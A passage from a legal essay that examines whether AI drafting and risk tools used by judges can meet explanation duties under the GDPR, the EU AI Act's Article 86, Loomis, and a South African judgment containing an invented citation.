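The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must be faithful to the procedure the firm used. CK had received an account that contradicted the result used against her, and the judges held that the firm had to explain the difference. But they did not give her the expert's list of scores, so she may have been unable to check the new explanation herself. If a firm objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or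 a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. For the tools used in courts, this could mean that a judge reads the vendor's instructions to the model even if the litigant cannot.

The ruling applies narrowly in litigation. The GDPR protects only human beings, so a company that loses a lawsuit cannot rely on this right. The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that it would apply only to "robot judges". In the earlier *SCHUFA* ruling (2023), the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. A litigant might argue that an AI system's recommendation is likewise an automated decision if the judge adopts nearly every recommendation it makes. It is uncertain whether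 this argument would succeed where the law requires a judge to decide.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act fits courts better because it covers tools that assist a human decision-maker. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. A lawyer's own research tool is not on the list, and the Act's preamble excludes purely administrative tools, such as those that anonymise judgments. Developers of high-risk systems must give the court enough information to interpret the output. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, taking into account the risk of relying on it too much.

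Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system's output has a significant adverse effect on them. The organisation that used the system must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

In the trade-secret dispute, a court might tell the rival: "The judge used a drafting tool to find precedents and prepare a first draft. She changed two sentences. The decision rests on P1, which she could not distinguish." This seems to cover both parts of Article 86, although it does not explain how the tool produced its draft. Article 86 fits courts better than the GDPR's right to an explanation, which does not cover tools that only assist a judge, but it may require less explanation of causes. A court could read Article 86 more broadly, since its wording resembles the GDPR's and, according to the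 preamble, explanations should enable people to exercise their rights. On that reading, the rival could ask why the tool favoured the owner.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed the main obligations for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter and, on its wording, has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A court could therefore conclude that nobody can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

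The Act applies to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The cut-off depends on when the first unit of a given type and model came onto the market, so a court that buys an unchanged product in 2029 may still be exempt. Vendors often replace the language model inside a drafting tool, and a court would have to decide whether that is a significant change.

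### Loomis and the American starting point

In the United States, the discussion usually begins with *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and received six years in prison. At sentencing, the judge referred to his high-risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the rating because the program's developer kept its method secret.

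The court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the answers and public records on which the rating was based, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it held that a rating may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must state other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports that include a rating must also warn judges about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its weights and doubts about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

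The Wisconsin court found it enough that Loomis could check the facts that went into his rating. The court in Luxembourg gave CK more, because she was entitled to know how the firm had used her data, in addition to her separate right of access to them.

Requiring independent support is also a weak safeguard because a judge who has read that a man is high-risk can nearly always point to his record or the seriousness of the offence. Those grounds may justify a six-year sentence, but they do not establish that he would have received six years without the rating. *Loomis* therefore protects defendants from sentences that nothing but the rating supports, but it does not protect a defendant whose rating raised his sentence from four years to six when either sentence was defensible.

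In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Deeks proposes that judges demand more explanation of algorithms and develop the requirements case by case, as common-law courts do with other rules. Courts could then require different explanations for different readers. One kind describes a whole model, for example through its training data, its performance on new cases and an audit of its results for bias. Other kinds explain an individual case or try to reproduce the model's reasoning. Deeks acknowledges that requiring explanations may reduce accuracy, cost money and expose trade secrets, but thinks public bodies should help decide what counts as an explanation instead of leaving it to companies.

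A sentencing judge has her own motives for requesting an explanation, including her duty to give reasons and the risk of reversal on appeal. But case law develops only when somebody brings a case, and a litigant who doesn't know that the judge used a tool cannot complain about it. Case law also develops more slowly than the models. *Loomis* concerned a fixed score, and a rule designed for it is of little use to a judge assessing a draft that might have come out differently on another run.

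### A judgment with a case that did not exist

Judges' own use of AI came up in the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), an appeal about school fees. A divorced father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge ruled for the mother and ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father continued to appeal. The father appealed against that order, and shortly before the hearing his lawyers listed about a dozen discrepancies in the acting judge's judgment. Some citations led to unrelated cases, and some quotations came from other judgments. The judgment also relied repeatedly on a case that did not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA". The mother's lawyers accepted the list, and her counsel had not supplied the false references.

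All three appeal judges dismissed the father's appeal on 31 July 2026, but they treated the faulty reasons differently. Wright and Mahosi found the order correct and declined to discuss AI. Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately, so her remarks on AI are not part of the majority judgment. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case. Because the acting judge had not yet been heard, she made no finding that he had used it. She then reconsidered the question using real authorities, reached the same result, and said she would send the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers.

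Opperman's reasons go beyond the false citations. She says it is essential to law that others can find and check it. She also quotes the Constitutional Court's view that written reasons explain a decision to the parties and the public and restrain arbitrary judging. In her view, a judgment must reflect what the judge thinks after consideration, not "the output of a process that lacks transparency". She would have held that the father had been denied his constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute if she had been able to find that a machine was the true decision-maker.

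She contrasts the case with *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, which India's Supreme Court decided on 2 July 2026. The Indian judges held that a ruling based on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the invented material made no difference to the result. In the Johannesburg case, both parties had agreed that the faulty judgment remained valid until an appeal court changed it.

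Under the Indian rule, an appeal court does not have to work out what influenced the judge, but the parties may have to litigate again over a decision that was right. In the school case, that could have meant more months of uncertainty for two children. Opperman's method avoids the delay, but only because an appeal court was available to do the work again. Neither approach would help the rival in the trade-secret dispute if the law firm's name had influenced the draft but every citation in the judgment were real.

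Courts elsewhere rely mainly on the judge's responsibility for the text. Opperman reports that British guidance makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name. Some judges also disclose their use of AI. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a tax case, Judge McNall said he had used AI to summarise documents for a procedural ruling. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* quotes him as saying that he decided the matter on paper and had no witness to assess. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reports that he checked the summaries, did no legal research with AI and weighed the arguments himself. His statement describes the tool's role in a few sentences, much as Article 86 would require, and the parties have to trust that it is accurate.

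### Must the reasons be connected to the causes?

These rulings leave open whether a good legal argument is enough when nobody knows what produced it. In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) argue that it is. They point out that nobody can trace in mechanical detail how a brain reaches a legal decision, and that the law has never required this. The legal test is whether the decision agrees with the law. An official speaks for an institution, so the reasons that count are the institution's rather than the official's own motives.

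People also reconstruct their motives afterwards, often wrongly. Slosser and Olsen regard this as a major reason why the law demands reviewable explanations from officials. The experiment in which judges appeared to be influenced by sympathy, but never mentioned it, supports their view. Everyday practice supports it too. A judge may adopt a paragraph from counsel's brief or a clerk's draft, and an appeal court asks only whether the paragraph is right.

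Sarid and Ben-Zvi, whose 2023 work Slosser and Olsen criticise, reply that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, meaning considerations that favour a decision and that the decision-maker took into account. One can ask an official for these reasons and examine the answer. Slosser and Olsen object that the answer may be a reconstruction, but the official is accountable for it in a way a model is not. The acting judge in Johannesburg may have to explain himself to a professional body, and no such body can discipline a model for giving a false account.

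Defenders of the first view can answer that the judge who signs a draft remains accountable for it. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge who uses AI, made this point in Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, calling it ridiculous for a judge to blame AI for an invented case. This answer works well for mistakes the judge could have found, such as an invented case. It works less well for the law firm's name, because a careful judge could check every sentence of the draft without discovering that the name had influenced it.

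The law does take some account of the causes of human decisions. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a decree by the Lord Chancellor because he owned shares in the company that had won. Nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him, and the decree would have been set aside however good its reasons were. The law excludes judges who have such shares rather than trying to trace the effect on their thinking. The equivalent for a drafting tool would be to remove the names of law firms before the tool processes the file, and then test whether other details reveal which firms are involved.

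The case for examining what caused a decision is strongest where the law permits either result. If the precedents require a win for the owner, a sound argument from P1 shows that the decision is right, whatever produced it. In an open case, sound arguments can support both outcomes, so a test of the reasons would approve either draft, and the hidden cause would decide who wins. Slosser and Olsen would judge explanations by a kind of Turing test, which a machine passes if its reasons are as good as a person's, but a biased system could pass that test in every open case.

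A tool's bias does more harm when many judges follow it, because it pushes all their decisions in the same direction. Suppose 100 judges each decide ten open cases a year, and owners ought to win half of them. If 50 judges favour owners by ten percentage points and the other 50 favour rivals by the same amount, owners still win about 500 of the 1,000 cases, although some individuals suffer an injustice. If all 100 follow a tool that favours owners by ten points, owners win about 600.

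Appeals may not correct the imbalance. If a trial judge makes ten mistakes and an appeal judge independently misses one in ten, one mistake goes uncorrected, but all ten may go uncorrected if both judges rely on the same faulty tool.

A good reply to this argument is that human judges share prejudices too, and a fault in software is easier to find and correct. An auditor can test a tool by changing the firm's name, which she could never do with 100 judges, and a developer can then fix the tool in every court at once. Slosser and Olsen themselves want institutions robust enough to withstand persuasive but false explanations from people or machines. But the reply works only if somebody investigates what causes a system's decisions. It therefore supports judging a single decision by its legal reasons while requiring tests of causes before and during the system's use.

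That division suits appeal courts, which can decide a case again on legal grounds without knowing how the first result was reached. It works less well for a litigant whose case is still open. Even if tests show that the firm's name changed 20 per cent of recommendations, he usually cannot prove that his was one of them. A court that accepts the tests could let a judge who has not seen the recommendation decide his case again.

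### Which demands the tools meet

The three tools help with different legal demands, and only in part.

| Legal demand | Weight display | Counterfactual explanation | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasons for the result | can point to relevant passages | can show which facts matter under a precedent | does not supply them |
| Procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR) | only if tests show it is faithful | can be enough if true of the system | too detailed by itself |
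| Role of the system in the procedure (AI Act) | no | no | yes, if the record is complete |
| Independent support for the result (*Loomis*) | no | can help test the support | no |
| The judge's own considered view (Opperman) | no | no | can cast doubt on it but not prove it |

A counterfactual explanation comes closest to what the Court of Justice suggested, but the Court referred only to variations in the personal data taken into account. The identity of the owner's lawyers is not the rival's personal data, so a company could list every change to the rival's own data that would have altered the result and still omit the change that mattered most. The broader duty to explain the principles actually applied might cover the lawyers' identity, but the ruling does not settle this.

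An audit trail is the natural source for an explanation under Article 86, but the court would have to shorten it, because a litigant who receives the entire log is no better off than CK would have been with the formula. A display of attention weights does not meet any of the legal requirements by itself. It may be most useful when the judge is preparing the judgment, because it can point her to a passage that she then has to assess.

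No tool can supply the judge's own considered view. If the audit log shows that she approved a forty-page draft after thirty seconds, an appeal court may infer that she did not consider it. Even if it shows three hours of work and many changes, she may have accepted the AI system's choice of winner at the start and spent the time on the wording. The law has always had to trust judges to form their own view, and its main safeguards are the judicial oath and the risk of discipline.

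The auditor's test with the changed law firm checks for the worst of the hidden influences, but neither the GDPR nor Article 86 expressly gives a litigant the right to demand it. Article 77 of the AI Act provides an indirect route. A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can obtain documentation about a high-risk system through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. If the documents do not establish whether the system violates those rights, the body can ask the regulator to organise technical tests. The Act forbids regulators to interfere with judges' judicial work, so they would probably have to run such tests on copies of old files rather than pending cases.
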